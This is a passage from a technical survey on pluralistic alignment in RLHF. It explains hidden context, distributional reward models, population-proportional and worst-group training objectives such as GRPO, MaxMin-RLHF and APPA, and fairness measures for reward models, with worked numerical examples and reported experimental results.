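| 1 | 45% |
| 0.5 | 40% |
| 0.1 | 12% |
| 0.02 (used for InstructGPT) | 0.004% |
| 0 | 0% |

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that without any penalty, the best model always gives the highest-scoring answer. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls this preference collapse.

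Setting $\beta$ to 1 would solve the problem only if the starting model favoured neither answer. A model that began by giving X 90% of the time would still give X 88% of the time after training. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* instead proposes an entropy term, which rewards the model for spreading its probability over several answers. The ideal model then gives each answer a probability proportional to $e^r$, here 45% for X and 55% for Y, whatever its starting probabilities.

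But the reward alone doesn't capture how raters' judgements are spread. A gap of -0.20 could mean that everyone slightly prefers Y, or that two groups hold strong and opposite views.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects raters' choices but is not in the reward model's input. Examples include a rater's identity, the instructions the rater received, and the rater's random mistakes.

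They imagine a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. A reward model trained without data on users' incomes learns to give this information a low score. The chatbot then leaves it out, which slightly pleases most users and badly hurts the students who need the money.

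Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that ordinary reward models rank answers by their Borda count, the average probability that an answer beats another. The proof assumes unlimited data, with every pair of answers compared equally often. Training stops when no change to a score would reduce the loss. At that point, each answer's predicted number of wins equals its actual number, so an answer with more wins must have a higher score.

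The Borda count can differ from both the majority's choice and the average benefit. In an example from their proof, three answers are worth different amounts to different raters:

| Answer | Worth to raters | Average worth | Share preferring it to each rival | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 to 60%, 0 to 40% | 6 | 60% over Q, 60% over R | 0.57 |
| Q | 3 to 90%, 1 to 10% | 2.8 | 40% over P, 90% over R | 0.60 |
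| R | 2 to everyone | 2 | 40% over P, 10% over Q | 0.33 |

The count includes a comparison of each answer with itself, scored as half a win. P beats both rivals and has the highest average worth, but Q gets the highest reward because it beats R so often. If the developer removed R, P would get the highest reward. The result depends on which other answers the raters see, as well as on who the raters are.

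Raters can also gain by lying. If the 60% who favour P claimed to prefer R to Q, Q's count would fall to 0.40 and P would win.

No method of analysing the comparisons can recover the average worth in every case, because comparisons record which answer people prefer but not how much it matters to them. Suppose an answer is worth 3 to half the raters and -1 to the rest, and its rival is worth 0 to everyone. Half the raters choose each answer. If the first answer were worth 1 and -3 instead, the raters would make the same choices, but its average worth would be -1 rather than 1. Ordinary reward models rank answers by average worth if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer, but the Pell Grant example doesn't meet that condition.

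### Predicting a range of scores

A distributional reward model outputs a range of possible scores for each answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested two versions, both trained on ordinary comparisons without information about the raters.

The first outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, which describe a bell curve. The probability that answer $a$ beats answer $b$ is

$$P(a \succ b) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2}}\right)$$

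where $\Phi$ is the cumulative probability of a standard bell curve. If the means are 1 point apart and both standard deviations are 0.5, $a$ wins 92% of the time. If both are 2, it wins only 64% of the time. The second version gives a probability to each of ten evenly spaced scores. It calculates how often a score drawn for $a$ would exceed one drawn for $b$, counting ties as half.

The model cannot learn the spread from a single pair of answers, because a close vote could come from a small difference in means or from large standard deviations. It needs comparisons of each answer with many others. An answer that divides people will lose to some very poor answers and beat some very good ones, which a single score cannot explain.

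Both versions treat the scores of the two answers as independent, which is often wrong. Suppose religious raters like two faith-based answers and other raters dislike both, but everyone agrees that one is better written. With a wide spread for each answer, the model would predict a fairly close vote, when the vote would be unanimous. The spread also doesn't show who disagrees, so a developer can't use it to tell whether a particular group objects.

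### A test with two conflicting instructions

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested their method on preference data from Anthropic. Raters were told to choose the more helpful answer in some comparisons and the less harmful one in others. The reward model's input didn't include this instruction, so the instruction was hidden context.

At first, the model could infer the raters' goal from the prompt, because most harmful requests came from the harmlessness data. To prevent this, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data for the opposite goal. GPT-3.5 agreed with the original raters only 63% of the time when given the same goal, so the new labels also added noise.

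They then trained reward models based on Llama 2 and tested them on 187 pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into helping with something harmful. One answer in each pair was safe and the other was harmful. They measured quality separately, by how often the reward models agreed with human raters about which of two answers was more helpful.

| Reward model | Training data | Preferred the harmful answer | Agreed with raters on helpfulness |
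|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and standard deviation | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Same, with cautious rule | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten scores | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Same, with cautious rule | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Predicting a spread did not help by itself. Both new models preferred harmful answers more often than the ordinary model did, until a cautious rule was added that ranks answers by the 1st percentile of their predicted scores instead of the mean. For a normal distribution, that is $\mu - 2.33\sigma$. Suppose a harmful answer has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.5, because it is very helpful but also dangerous, while a refusal has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The harmful answer has the higher mean, but the rule ranks the refusal higher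 because it scores -0.2, against -1.5 for the harmful answer.

With the ten-score model, the cautious rule reduced harmful choices from 60 to 25 of the 187 pairs, compared with 47 for the ordinary model. Siththaranjan and colleagues say that caution did not hurt accuracy on harmless prompts, but both cautious models agreed with raters about 2 percentage points less often than the ordinary model. That loss is small compared with the reduction in harmful choices. For the ten-score model, it came from predicting a spread, since adding the cautious rule did not change how often the model agreed with raters.

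The researchers also used the spread to estimate how much hidden context the data contained:

$$r^2 = \frac{\text{variance of the mean scores}}{\text{variance of the mean scores} + \text{average variance within answers}}$$

An $r^2$ of 1 means that the text fully explains the scores. For the bell-curve model, $r^2$ was 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and 0.53 on the two combined. For the ten-score model, it was 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both models had their lowest $r^2$ on the combined data, where the instructions conflicted. But the bell-curve model's 0.53 on that data matched the ten-score model's result on the harmlessness data, which had a single instruction. A developer can therefore use $r^2$ to compare datasets with the same model, but not to judge one dataset on its own.

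This experiment used conflicting instructions rather than groups with different politics, and the researchers did not train a chatbot, so it does not show an opinion shift. The cautious rule could even work against minorities on political questions. If low-income students value the Pell Grant information highly and everyone else finds it mildly annoying, its lowest scores come from the people it annoys. The rule would then favour a bland answer that nobody minds, which avoids the disagreement without representing it.

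### Inferring group sizes from comparisons

A developer who wants a model to give X 45% of the time needs a training target other than the highest reward. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, designed one that needs no information about who the raters are. They put people into groups according to their favourite answer, and set four requirements for turning rankings into a model's answers:

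- Monotonicity: ranking an answer higher must not make the model less likely to give it.
- Pareto efficiency: if everyone prefers one answer to another, the model must favour it.
- Population-proportional alignment: each answer's probability must be at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the share of people whose favourite it is. If $\alpha$ is 1, the two match exactly.
- Population-bounded manipulability: a group that lies about its rankings must not be able to raise its favourite above a limit set by the group's size.

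Ordinary RLHF without a penalty fails the last two requirements. If 50.1% of people prefer X, it gives X every time, and a tiny change in the vote can switch every answer to Y. Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a model that no other model can beat in a majority vote, has the same problem.

The algorithm uses the fact that people whose favourite is X prefer X to every other answer. Their share of the population therefore cannot exceed X's support in its worst comparison. For each answer $i$, the algorithm finds this upper limit and makes the answer's probability proportional to it:

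$$u_i = \min_{j \ne i} P(i \succ j), \qquad \pi(i) = \frac{u_i}{\sum_j u_j}$$

With only X and Y, the limits are 0.45 and 0.55. They add up to 1, so the model gives X exactly 45% of the time. With more answers, the comparisons may not contain enough information for an exact match. Consider two invented populations choosing among X, Y and Z:

| | Rankings | Favourite is X | Favourite is Y | Favourite is Z |
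|---|---|---|---|---|
| First population | 60% X, Y, Z; 40% Z, Y, X | 60% | 0% | 40% |
| Second population | 20% X, Y, Z; 40% Y, X, Z; 40% Z, X, Y | 20% | 40% | 40% |

In both populations, 60% of people prefer X to Y, 60% prefer X to Z, and 60% prefer Y to Z, so no method that uses only comparisons can tell the populations apart. The upper limits are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.4, so the algorithm gives X about 43% of the time and Y and Z about 29% each. Every group in either population gets at least 1/1.4 = 71% of its proper share, but in the first population the model still gives Y about 29% of the time, although Y is nobody's favourite. With the entropy term, that would rise to about 33%.

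The guarantee gets weaker as the number of answers grows. Kim and colleagues proved that with $M$ possible answers, no method based on comparisons can guarantee every group more than $2/M$ of its share in all populations. Their limit on manipulation is also loose, since a group with 20% of the population could in the worst case raise its favourite answer to 60%. The population here means the people who supplied the comparisons, so without weights the original 80:20 pool would still produce X 60% of the time.

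Kim and colleagues first tested the algorithm on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. Ordinary RLHF's choice beat a randomly selected film in 78% of comparisons, but it left out every group except one. The proportional method won 60% of comparisons and gave every group at least 49% of its share. Adding a factor that favours answers with higher limits raised the win rate to 78%, but reduced the lowest group's share to zero.

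They then trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model. One test used simulated people's rankings of ten colours. The other two used GPT-4.1 to judge answers for people who wanted different levels of expertise or different writing styles. The win rate is how often these simulated judges preferred the trained model to the original.

| Test | Win rate, proportional | Win rate, DPO | Lowest share received, proportional | Lowest share received, DPO |
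|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 61.6% | 85.7% | 8.8% | 0.0% |
| Expertise | 76.1% | 77.0% | 14.3% | 13.2% |
| Style | 84.0% | 84.8% | 50.1% | 37.9% |

The last two columns show what fraction of its proper share the worst-represented group received. The proportional method did better in all three tests, but only slightly for expertise, and one colour still appeared less than a tenth as often as it should have. A model that matches the population must sometimes give less popular answers, so the lower win rates do not necessarily mean worse writing. The tests did not cover capability or contested opinions, so the results show only that the method can spread a model's answers more evenly in simple cases.

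### Predicting opinions without a survey

Both of these methods need preference feedback from the relevant population. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Pluralism*, tried to predict a country's opinions without using anyone's survey answers. Instead of training a model, they give it a series of prompts:

1. A language model chooses which attributes matter for a question. Age and gender are always included, and it can add education, religion and ethnicity.
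2. The method combines these attributes into groups, such as Christian men aged 15 to 64 with a university degree. It estimates each group's size by multiplying the national shares of its attributes, then removes unlikely combinations.
3. For each group, a model invents a person and writes several different opinions that people like this might hold.
4. A model predicts a distribution of survey answers for each opinion. The method averages these within each group and then across groups.

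On average, this produces about 32 groups and 88 opinions for each question in each country. Writing several opinions per group avoids assuming that everyone in a group agrees, a weakness of many methods that predict a named group's preferences.

Wu and colleagues tested this on 28,763 country-question pairs from GlobalOpinionQA. They compared it with Modular Pluralism, which averages the predictions of models trained on text from different communities. The table shows the average Jensen-Shannon distance from the real answers, where lower is better.

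| Model | Modular Pluralism | Demographic Pluralism, population weights | Demographic Pluralism, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.329 | 0.288 | 0.287 |
| Phi-3.5 | 0.337 | 0.275 | 0.267 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.355 | 0.275 | 0.268 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.337 | 0.284 | 0.276 |

The best version reduced the distance by 8.4 to 26.4%, a range that includes a separate analysis of health and environment questions. Using several opinions per group mattered most on the full set of questions. In a check against individual survey responses, the best version reduced the distance for demographic groups from 0.381 to 0.267, so the improvement in the national results was not due only to errors in different groups cancelling out.

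Some of the improvement could still come from making predictions less concentrated. The prompts tend to produce one opinion in favour, one against and one in between, and their average will be fairly even whatever the group believes. With Mistral-7B, the distance fell from 0.32 to 0.26 on questions where no answer had more than 60% support, but only from 0.34 to 0.32 on the others. Wu and colleagues found that predictions for the less popular answers also improved, which suggests that the method does more than flatten the results. Comparing it with a baseline that gave every answer the same probability would show how much of the improvement goes beyond flattening.

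### Why equal weights beat population weights

Giving every group the same weight usually worked slightly better than weighting groups by size. This is surprising, because exact predictions for each group, weighted by its true size, would add up to the national result. Wu and colleagues explain that groups with larger weights tended to have larger prediction errors, so weighting by size gave the less accurate predictions more influence.

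Suppose one group contains half the population and five others contain a tenth each. If the prediction is 20 points too high for the large group and 4 points too high for each of the others, weighting the groups by population gives an error of 12 points. Equal weights reduce the contribution of these prediction errors to 6.7 points. But equal weights also misstate the groups' sizes, so they help only when the error this adds is smaller than the reduction in prediction error.

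The difference was below 0.01 in every comparison, much smaller than the improvement over Modular Pluralism. The population weights were also approximate, because multiplying national shares ignores links between attributes such as religion and ethnicity. Wu and colleagues do not know why the larger groups had larger errors, and they say equal weighting is not a general rule. With real raters, larger groups usually have smaller errors because they tend to supply more people.

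The result of weighting groups equally also depends on how the developer divides the population, as Wu and Bodhwani point out. In the two-group example, equal weights correctly give X 45% support. If the developer splits group A into younger and older people with the same opinions, A gets two thirds of the weight and support for X rises to 53%, so X wins even though nobody has changed their mind.

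This method predicts survey results. It does not make a chatbot express a wider range of opinions, and the researchers say its predictions should not replace surveys or consultation with the people affected.

### When a spread of answers is useful

Matching a population's opinions makes sense when a model is simulating survey responses or estimating public opinion. It makes less sense for questions of fact, because a widely held belief can be wrong. A system that has to act must also choose one option, even if people disagree about which is best.

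On contested questions, a model's answers can match the spread of opinion in a population without being useful to any one person. Suppose that, to match the population, a chatbot argues for X in 45% of conversations and for Y in the rest. A user who asks once hears only one side, chosen at random, and may take it for the chatbot's settled view. An answer that explains both positions and how many people hold each would give every user more information.

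Wu and Bodhwani distinguish three goals for a model: covering the range of opinions in one answer, following a perspective the user specifies, and giving answers in the same proportions as a population. A model that succeeds at one may fail at another. For example, if people's answers split 70%, 20% and 10%, a model that predicts 70%, 30% and 0% misplaces only 10% of the probability but leaves out an opinion held by one person in ten.

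### Telling disagreement from noise

A spread of judgements can come from random mistakes as well as from disagreement. Suppose everyone prefers Y, but 90% of ratings are random clicks. X would receive half of the random clicks, or 45% of all ratings, the same share as in the two-group example. Distributional reward models count both disagreement and random mistakes as hidden context, so they cannot distinguish between these cases. A model trained to match the 45% would reproduce the random clicks as if they were real preferences for X.

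Asking the same raters again would help separate disagreement from random ratings. If people in the two groups have firm opinions, nearly all of them will choose the same answer twice, compared with only about half if 90% of ratings are random. Some raters in PRISM scored the same answer very differently on different occasions, so developers cannot assume that all of the spread in real data is disagreement.

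A language model's predictions can also be spread out because the model has learned too little about the question, as Wu and Bodhwani note. The survey results used as a target contain random error too. If 9 of 20 people in a group choose X, the estimate is 45%, with a standard error of 11 percentage points. A model that predicts 55% for that group may be closer to the truth than one that matches the survey exactly.

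## Protecting the worst-served group: worst-group objectives and fairness penalties

Matching a population gives a small group influence only in proportion to its size. If group B made up 5% of the population instead of half, correct weighting would put support for X at 67.5%, and optimisation could then almost eliminate the answer that most of B prefers. A worst-group objective instead minimises the loss of whichever group the model currently serves worst, however small it is.

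### Raising the weight of the group with the highest loss

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, added this objective to DPO. Let $L_g(\pi)$ be the average DPO loss on group $g$'s comparisons. Ordinary DPO minimises the average over all comparisons. Group-robust preference optimization instead solves

$$\min_{\pi} \max_{g} L_g(\pi) \;=\; \min_{\pi} \max_{\alpha} \sum_g \alpha_g L_g(\pi)$$

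where the weights $\alpha_g$ cannot be negative and add up to 1. The two sides are equal because the highest possible weighted average puts all the weight on the group with the highest loss.

In practice, the algorithm shifts the weights gradually as it trains the model, repeating four steps:

1. Draw a comparison at random from the whole dataset and note which group it came from.
2. Calculate the model's loss $\ell$ on that comparison, and multiply the group's weight by $e^{\eta N \ell / N_g}$. Here $N$ is the total number of comparisons, $N_g$ is the number from this group, and $\eta$ sets how fast the weights change.
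3. Rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1.
4. Adjust the model to reduce the loss, multiplying the size of the adjustment by $N\alpha_g/N_g$.

The factor $N/N_g$ compensates for group size. A group with a tenth of the data comes up a tenth of the time, but each of its comparisons counts ten times as much. Suppose two groups of equal size start with equal weights and have losses of 0.74 and 0.64, and $\eta$ is 1. One comparison from each group changes the weights to about 0.55 and 0.45. The weights keep moving towards the first group until its loss is no longer higher than the second group's.

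Ramesh and colleagues proved that the algorithm approaches the best possible worst-group loss if the loss is convex, as it is when training changes only the model's last layer. The remaining error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of steps. The same guarantee takes 50 times as many steps when the smallest group supplies 1% of the data as when it supplies half.

### Why the model needs to know who is asking

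The method includes the group's identity in the prompt, so the model can give each group a different answer. In the survey experiment, each prompt began with "Opinion of people in" and the name of a country. In the two-group example, the model could learn that 70% of A and 20% of B prefer X.

With this label, no group has to give anything up for another. Ramesh and colleagues show that the ideal model is then the same with or without the worst-group objective. The objective matters only because real models have limited data, capacity and training time. It directs more of the training towards the groups that are hardest for the model to learn.

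A chatbot often doesn't know which group its user belongs to. Without the label, it must learn a single probability $q$ that a rater prefers X, and the two groups' losses are

$$L_A = -0.7\ln q - 0.3\ln(1-q), \qquad L_B = -0.2\ln q - 0.8\ln(1-q)$$

| Training | Weight on A | Predicted support for X | Loss for A | Loss for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pool | 0.8 | 60% | 0.632 | 0.835 |
| Population weights | 0.5 | 45% | 0.738 | 0.638 |
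| Worst-group objective | 0.6 | 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 |

The worst-group objective makes the model indifferent, because the groups' losses are equal only when $q$ is 0.5. This is much better for B than training on the original pool, but it moves the model closer to A's preference than population weights would, even though most of the population prefers Y.

Group A receives more weight because its members disagree with each other more than group B's do. Even a model trained only for group A could not reduce that group's loss below 0.611, because 30% of its members disagree with the majority. The limit for group B is 0.500. A group's loss can be high because the model serves the group badly or because the group's choices are hard to predict, and the objective does not distinguish between the two.

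As an extreme case, suppose everyone in A clicks at random. A's loss can never fall below 0.693, and reaches that value only when the model gives each option a probability of 0.5. The objective gives A all the weight, so the model learns nothing from B's clear preference for Y.

Adding the label back prevents A's noise from changing the best answer for B, but the noise can still misdirect training. In the original example, once A's loss reaches its minimum of 0.611, lowering B's loss below that level doesn't improve the worst-group objective. The model could then predict that 42% of B prefers X, when the true figure is 20%, without penalty.

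### Correcting for noisy groups

Ramesh and colleagues warn that focusing on the worst group can reduce average performance. They therefore propose a version that combines the two goals:

$$L_\chi(\pi) = (1-\chi)\sum_g \mu_g L_g(\pi) + \chi \max_g L_g(\pi)$$

The developer chooses the ordinary weights $\mu_g$, which could be population shares. If $\chi$ is 0, the method minimises the weighted average, and if $\chi$ is 1, only the worst group counts.

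Choosing $\chi$ is difficult, and Ramesh and colleagues leave it to future work. In the two-group example without labels, with $\mu$ at 0.5 for each group, predicted support for X is $0.45 + 0.25\chi$ until $\chi$ reaches 0.2. Predicted support is then 0.5, favoring neither option, and raising $\chi$ further doesn't change it. A small $\chi$ limits how much a noisy group can distort the result, but it also limits protection for a group the model really does serve badly.

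A more direct correction would be to subtract from each group's loss the minimum that any model could achieve for that group. With population weights, A's loss is 0.127 above its minimum and B's is 0.138 above, so B is the worse-served group by this measure. Equalising these excess losses gives X 44.5% support, close to the population's 45%. The developer could estimate each minimum by training a separate model for each group, but the estimates would be unreliable for small groups, because a model that memorised their few comparisons would make the minimum look too low.

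Subtracting the limit still wouldn't identify random clicks. If everyone in A clicked at random, equalising the excess losses would give A 48% of the weight and predict 34% support for X. As with a distributional reward model, only repeated ratings could distinguish a group evenly split between firm views from one that clicks at random.

### Tests with simulated groups and five countries

Ramesh and colleagues first tested the method on two simulated groups, with 300 comparisons in total. When the groups differed mainly in size, weighting each comparison by the inverse of its group's size worked nearly as well as the worst-group objective. When the groups were the same size but one was harder to learn, size weights had no effect, while the worst-group objective reduced the highest group loss.

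In some simulations, the method's version based on Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) had a lower worst-group loss than ordinary IPO but chose answers that were less valuable to the worst-served group. IPO is a relative of DPO that aims for a fixed gap between the preferred and rejected answers, to avoid pushing the model towards certainty. Ramesh and colleagues also acknowledge that their method offers little advantage when groups are similar in size and difficulty.

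To test real opinions, the researchers used answers from GlobalOpinionQA and the small language model Gemma-2B. The five groups were Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, each with 309 to 712 examples. For every question, the researchers treated the country's most common answer as preferred and a random alternative as rejected. They compared ordinary IPO with the worst-group version, averaging the results over five training runs.

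The worst-group version had a lower loss and higher accuracy for the worst-served country, and a smaller gap between the best- and worst-served countries. Accuracy is how often the model ranked a country's preferred answer above the rejected one. The paper shows these results in charts without listing the scores.

During training, the algorithm raised the weights of the second and fifth groups, which had started with low accuracy. If the charts number the countries in the order the paper lists them, these were Egypt and Japan. Japan had the most data of the five, so a shortage of examples would not explain its low accuracy, and weighting by group size would not fix it.

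But the researchers did not compare their method against size weights in this test, so some of the improvement may have come from equalising the groups' influence. The test set was also small. It held a tenth of China's data, about 31 examples, so an accuracy of 70% in a single run has a standard error of about 8 percentage points.

This test also could not reveal the problem with noisy groups, because it used only each country's most common answer, which removed the disagreement within each country. A developer could do the same to keep noise out of the weights, but this would also remove minority opinions within each group.

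The test shows that the model got better at predicting the most common opinion in a country named in the prompt. Ramesh and colleagues did not test which positions the model would take in an ordinary conversation, or whether training affected its general capability.

### Finding groups without labels: MaxMin-RLHF

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, address the case where the developer doesn't know which group each rater belongs to. They first show that a single reward model cannot adequately represent diverse preferences. In the two-group example, the reward gap is 0.85 for group A and -1.39 for group B, so any single gap will be wrong by at least 1.12 for one of them.

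Their method instead learns several reward models using expectation-maximization, which alternates between estimating which reward model best explains each set of choices and retraining the models using those estimates. This gradually groups raters with similar preferences without asking their age or politics.

This works best with many comparisons from each person. If each of the 100 raters judged only X against Y, the procedure could separate the 60 who chose X from the 40 who chose Y, but these would not be groups A and B, because it could not distinguish the 24 people in A who chose Y from the 16 in B who did. The groups it finds may also have no obvious social meaning, which would make it hard for a developer to say whom the method protects.

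Once it has the reward models, MaxMin-RLHF trains the language model to maximise the lowest expected reward:

$$\max_{\pi} \min_{k} \mathbb{E}\big[r_k(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

where $r_k$ is the reward model for group $k$. Chakraborty and colleagues base this on the egalitarian principle in social choice theory, which judges an outcome by how it treats the worst-off. They report that the method worked in experiments with GPT-2 and Tulu2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters.

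Rewards, unlike losses, are hard to compare between groups, because only gaps between scores matter and each group's zero point is therefore arbitrary. The next table shows how the choice of zero affects the result in the two-group example, leaving out the penalty $\beta$.

| Scores for A (X, Y) | Scores for B (X, Y) | How often the model gives X |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85, 0 | 0, 1.39 | 62% |
| 0.42, -0.42 | -0.69, 0.69 | 50% |
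| 0.85, 0 | 10, 11.39 | 100% |

All three rows describe the same preferences. In the last row, group B appears so well off that the objective gives it no weight. A developer therefore needs a rule for putting the groups' scores on a common scale, and that rule partly determines which group counts as worst-served.

MaxMin-RLHF also requires a lot of computation. *MPO* (2025), which proposes a less computationally intensive way to combine models trained on different preferences, notes that MaxMin-RLHF has to train several reward models and then run reinforcement learning with them. The paper adds that balancing competing objectives makes training unstable.

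### Averaging, taking the minimum or adapting the weights

If each group has its own reward model, the developer can combine the models' scores in several ways. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) compared four: the average score, the minimum, the maximum, and an adaptive rule that gives more weight to groups the model has served badly so far. The training is federated, so each group keeps its own survey data and sends only scores to a central server.

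The experiments used a small Gemma model trained to predict survey answers from GlobalOpinionQA, with each country treated as a group. In one task, the model ranked the possible answers. Its Borda score gave credit for each answer placed in the same position as in the country's own ranking, with more credit for higher positions and a score of 1 for a perfect ranking.

| Rule | Average across countries | Worst-served country |
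|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Minimum | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Maximum | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Adaptive | 0.61 | 0.45 |

The adaptive rule had the highest average score, but simple averaging was best for the worst-served country. The paper's discussion gives 0.61 as the adaptive rule's score for the worst-served country, but its table gives that figure as the rule's average across countries.

The maximum rule rewards the model for pleasing whichever country it already suits best, yet it served the worst-off country as well as the adaptive rule did. This suggests the countries' preferences conflicted too little for a strong test of fairness. Srewa and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset may make it relatively easy to satisfy all groups at once.

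### APPA

Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, developed the adaptive rule further and tested it on three models with between 0.6 and 3 billion parameters. APPA, short for Adaptive Preference Pluralistic Alignment, keeps a running average $h_g$ of each group's scores. At each step, it multiplies the old average by 0.8 and adds 0.2 times the latest score. The group's weight is then

$$\alpha_g = \frac{e^{(1-h_g)/0.1}}{\sum_{g'} e^{(1-h_{g'})/0.1}}$$

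If two groups have running averages of 0.8 and 0.7, their weights are 0.27 and 0.73. The better-served group still has some influence, whereas it would have none under the minimum rule. APPA combines the groups' scores $r_g$ into one reward, $\log\big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_g e^{\alpha_g r_g}\big)$, where $n$ is the number of groups.

APPA returns to a simple average when the groups' scores are nearly equal. To decide this, it calculates a fairness index for each question:

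$$FI = \frac{1}{1 + (\text{standard deviation}/\text{mean})^2}$$

It averages this index over the questions and switches when the result reaches 0.99. This threshold still allows a gap between groups, since scores of 0.8 and 0.7 on a question give an index of 0.996. Two groups that both score 0.1 have an index of 1, so a high value doesn't mean that the model serves either group well.

APPA improved the worst-served group's score by up to 28% compared with averaging. The 28% gain comes from one of the ranking tests in the next table, which shows that group's Borda score.

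| Survey | Model | Average | Minimum | APPA | APPA compared with average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalOpinionQA | Gemma-2-2B | 0.359 | 0.420 | 0.461 | +28% |
| GlobalOpinionQA | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.417 | 0.431 | 0.487 | +17% |
| GlobalOpinionQA | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.353 | 0.409 | 0.429 | +22% |
| OpinionQA | Gemma-2-2B | 0.309 | 0.312 | 0.315 | +2% |
| OpinionQA | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.270 | 0.294 | 0.285 | +6% |
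| OpinionQA | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.210 | 0.237 | 0.230 | +10% |

The 28% looks large partly because averaging had made results worse for the worst-served country. Gemma scored 0.434 for its worst-served country before any training, so APPA improved on the original model by only 6%. On OpinionQA, the gains were smaller, and the minimum rule did better than APPA for the worst-served group with two of the three models.

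In a second task, the models predicted what share of a group would choose each answer. APPA improved the worst-served group's score by only 2 to 4% over averaging for Gemma and Llama, but by 15% for Qwen on GlobalOpinionQA. The tables report no margins of error, so the smallest differences could be due to chance.

The minimum rule often did worse than APPA for the worst-served group, even though it targets that group. One reason is that it uses feedback from only one group per question. It also identifies the worst-served group separately for each question, while the evaluation first averages each group's scores over all the questions. APPA's running averages are closer to what the evaluation measures.

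Ramesh and colleagues' survey prompt names a group, but APPA's asks what "a typical group" would choose, so the model must find one answer that suits everyone. For OpinionQA, the groups score the model's predictions using the Wasserstein distance. In the two-group example, if the model predicts that a share $p$ will choose X, A's score is $1-|p-0.7|$ and B's is $1-|p-0.2|$. The average is 0.75 for any $p$ between 0.2 and 0.7, so maximizing it doesn't favor a compromise. The lower of the two scores is highest at $p=0.45$, where each group scores 0.75.

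This way of scoring avoids giving a group extra weight just because its members disagree, since a model can match a divided group's distribution perfectly even though it cannot correctly predict every choice the members make. The compromise still depends only on the most extreme groups, so the minimum rule would still give 45% if ten more groups also had 70% support for X.

Both experiments used opinions predicted by PluralLLM, a federated version of Group Preference Optimization, as the groups' targets for training and evaluation. The scores therefore measure how closely the models matched estimates of what each group thinks. Srewa and colleagues checked that APPA's models followed the required answer format, but did not test general quality or the opinions the models expressed in conversation.

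### Measuring whether a reward model is fair

A developer can also try to make the reward model itself treat groups more equally. Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, define a group's agreement rate as the share of its members' comparisons on which the reward model prefers the same answer. The disparity is the largest difference between any two groups:

$$\Delta = \max_{s,t} \left| a(s) - a(t) \right|$$

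where $a(s)$ is group $s$'s agreement rate. A reward model that agrees with 65% of one group's comparisons and 58% of another's has a disparity of 7 percentage points.

Li and colleagues used PRISM to measure this disparity in nine public reward models across nine characteristics, including age, gender, religion and location. The disparity ranged from 0.8 to 5.6 points for gender and from 7.8 to 16.1 for religion. Differences by religion, ethnicity and location were the most consistently significant. They suggest that an uneven global distribution of raters may be the cause, but they had no data on who had trained the reward models.

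The disparity exaggerates differences between small groups because it compares only the highest and lowest rates. The agreement rate for PRISM's five Hindus, with about 18 comparisons each, would have a random error of at least 5 percentage points. A characteristic with many small categories, such as religion, will therefore tend to have a larger disparity than gender even if the reward model treats everyone alike.

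Unequal agreement can also come from disagreement within groups. In the two-group example, a reward model built for A would prefer X and agree with 70% of A's choices, while one built for B would prefer Y and agree with 80% of B's. The disparity would be 10 percentage points even with a separate model for each group, so zero disparity is not always a sensible target.

Li and colleagues also tested whether reward models favour the views of certain groups. They had language models such as GPT-4o answer controversial questions as a member of each group, then compared the average reward for each group's answers. Answers written as a non-religious person scored -6.33, compared with -7.08 for a Muslim and -7.23 for a Buddhist. Answers written as a non-binary person scored lower than those written as a man or a woman. Because language models wrote the answers, the differences may partly reflect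 stereotypes or writing quality.

### FaRM: penalising unequal scores

Fair Reward Modeling (FaRM) retrains an existing reward model on pairs of these role-played answers. Li and colleagues selected pairs that answered the same question from different groups' perspectives and had received very different scores. FaRM then minimises

$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\big(r_\theta(x,a_1) - r_\theta(x,a_2)\big)^2\right] + \lambda\,\|\theta - \theta_0\|^2$$

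where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the two answers, $\theta$ stands for the reward model's parameters, and $\theta_0$ for their original values. The first term penalises any difference between the two scores. The second keeps the reward model close to the original. If $\lambda$ is 1, nothing changes. If it is 0, a model that gives every answer the same score would be a perfect solution.

The next table shows the results for two reward models. The disparity is the average over the nine characteristics, and the other rows are benchmark scores out of 100.

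| | Gemma 2B, original | Gemma 2B, FaRM | Llama 3.2 3B, original | Llama 3.2 3B, FaRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
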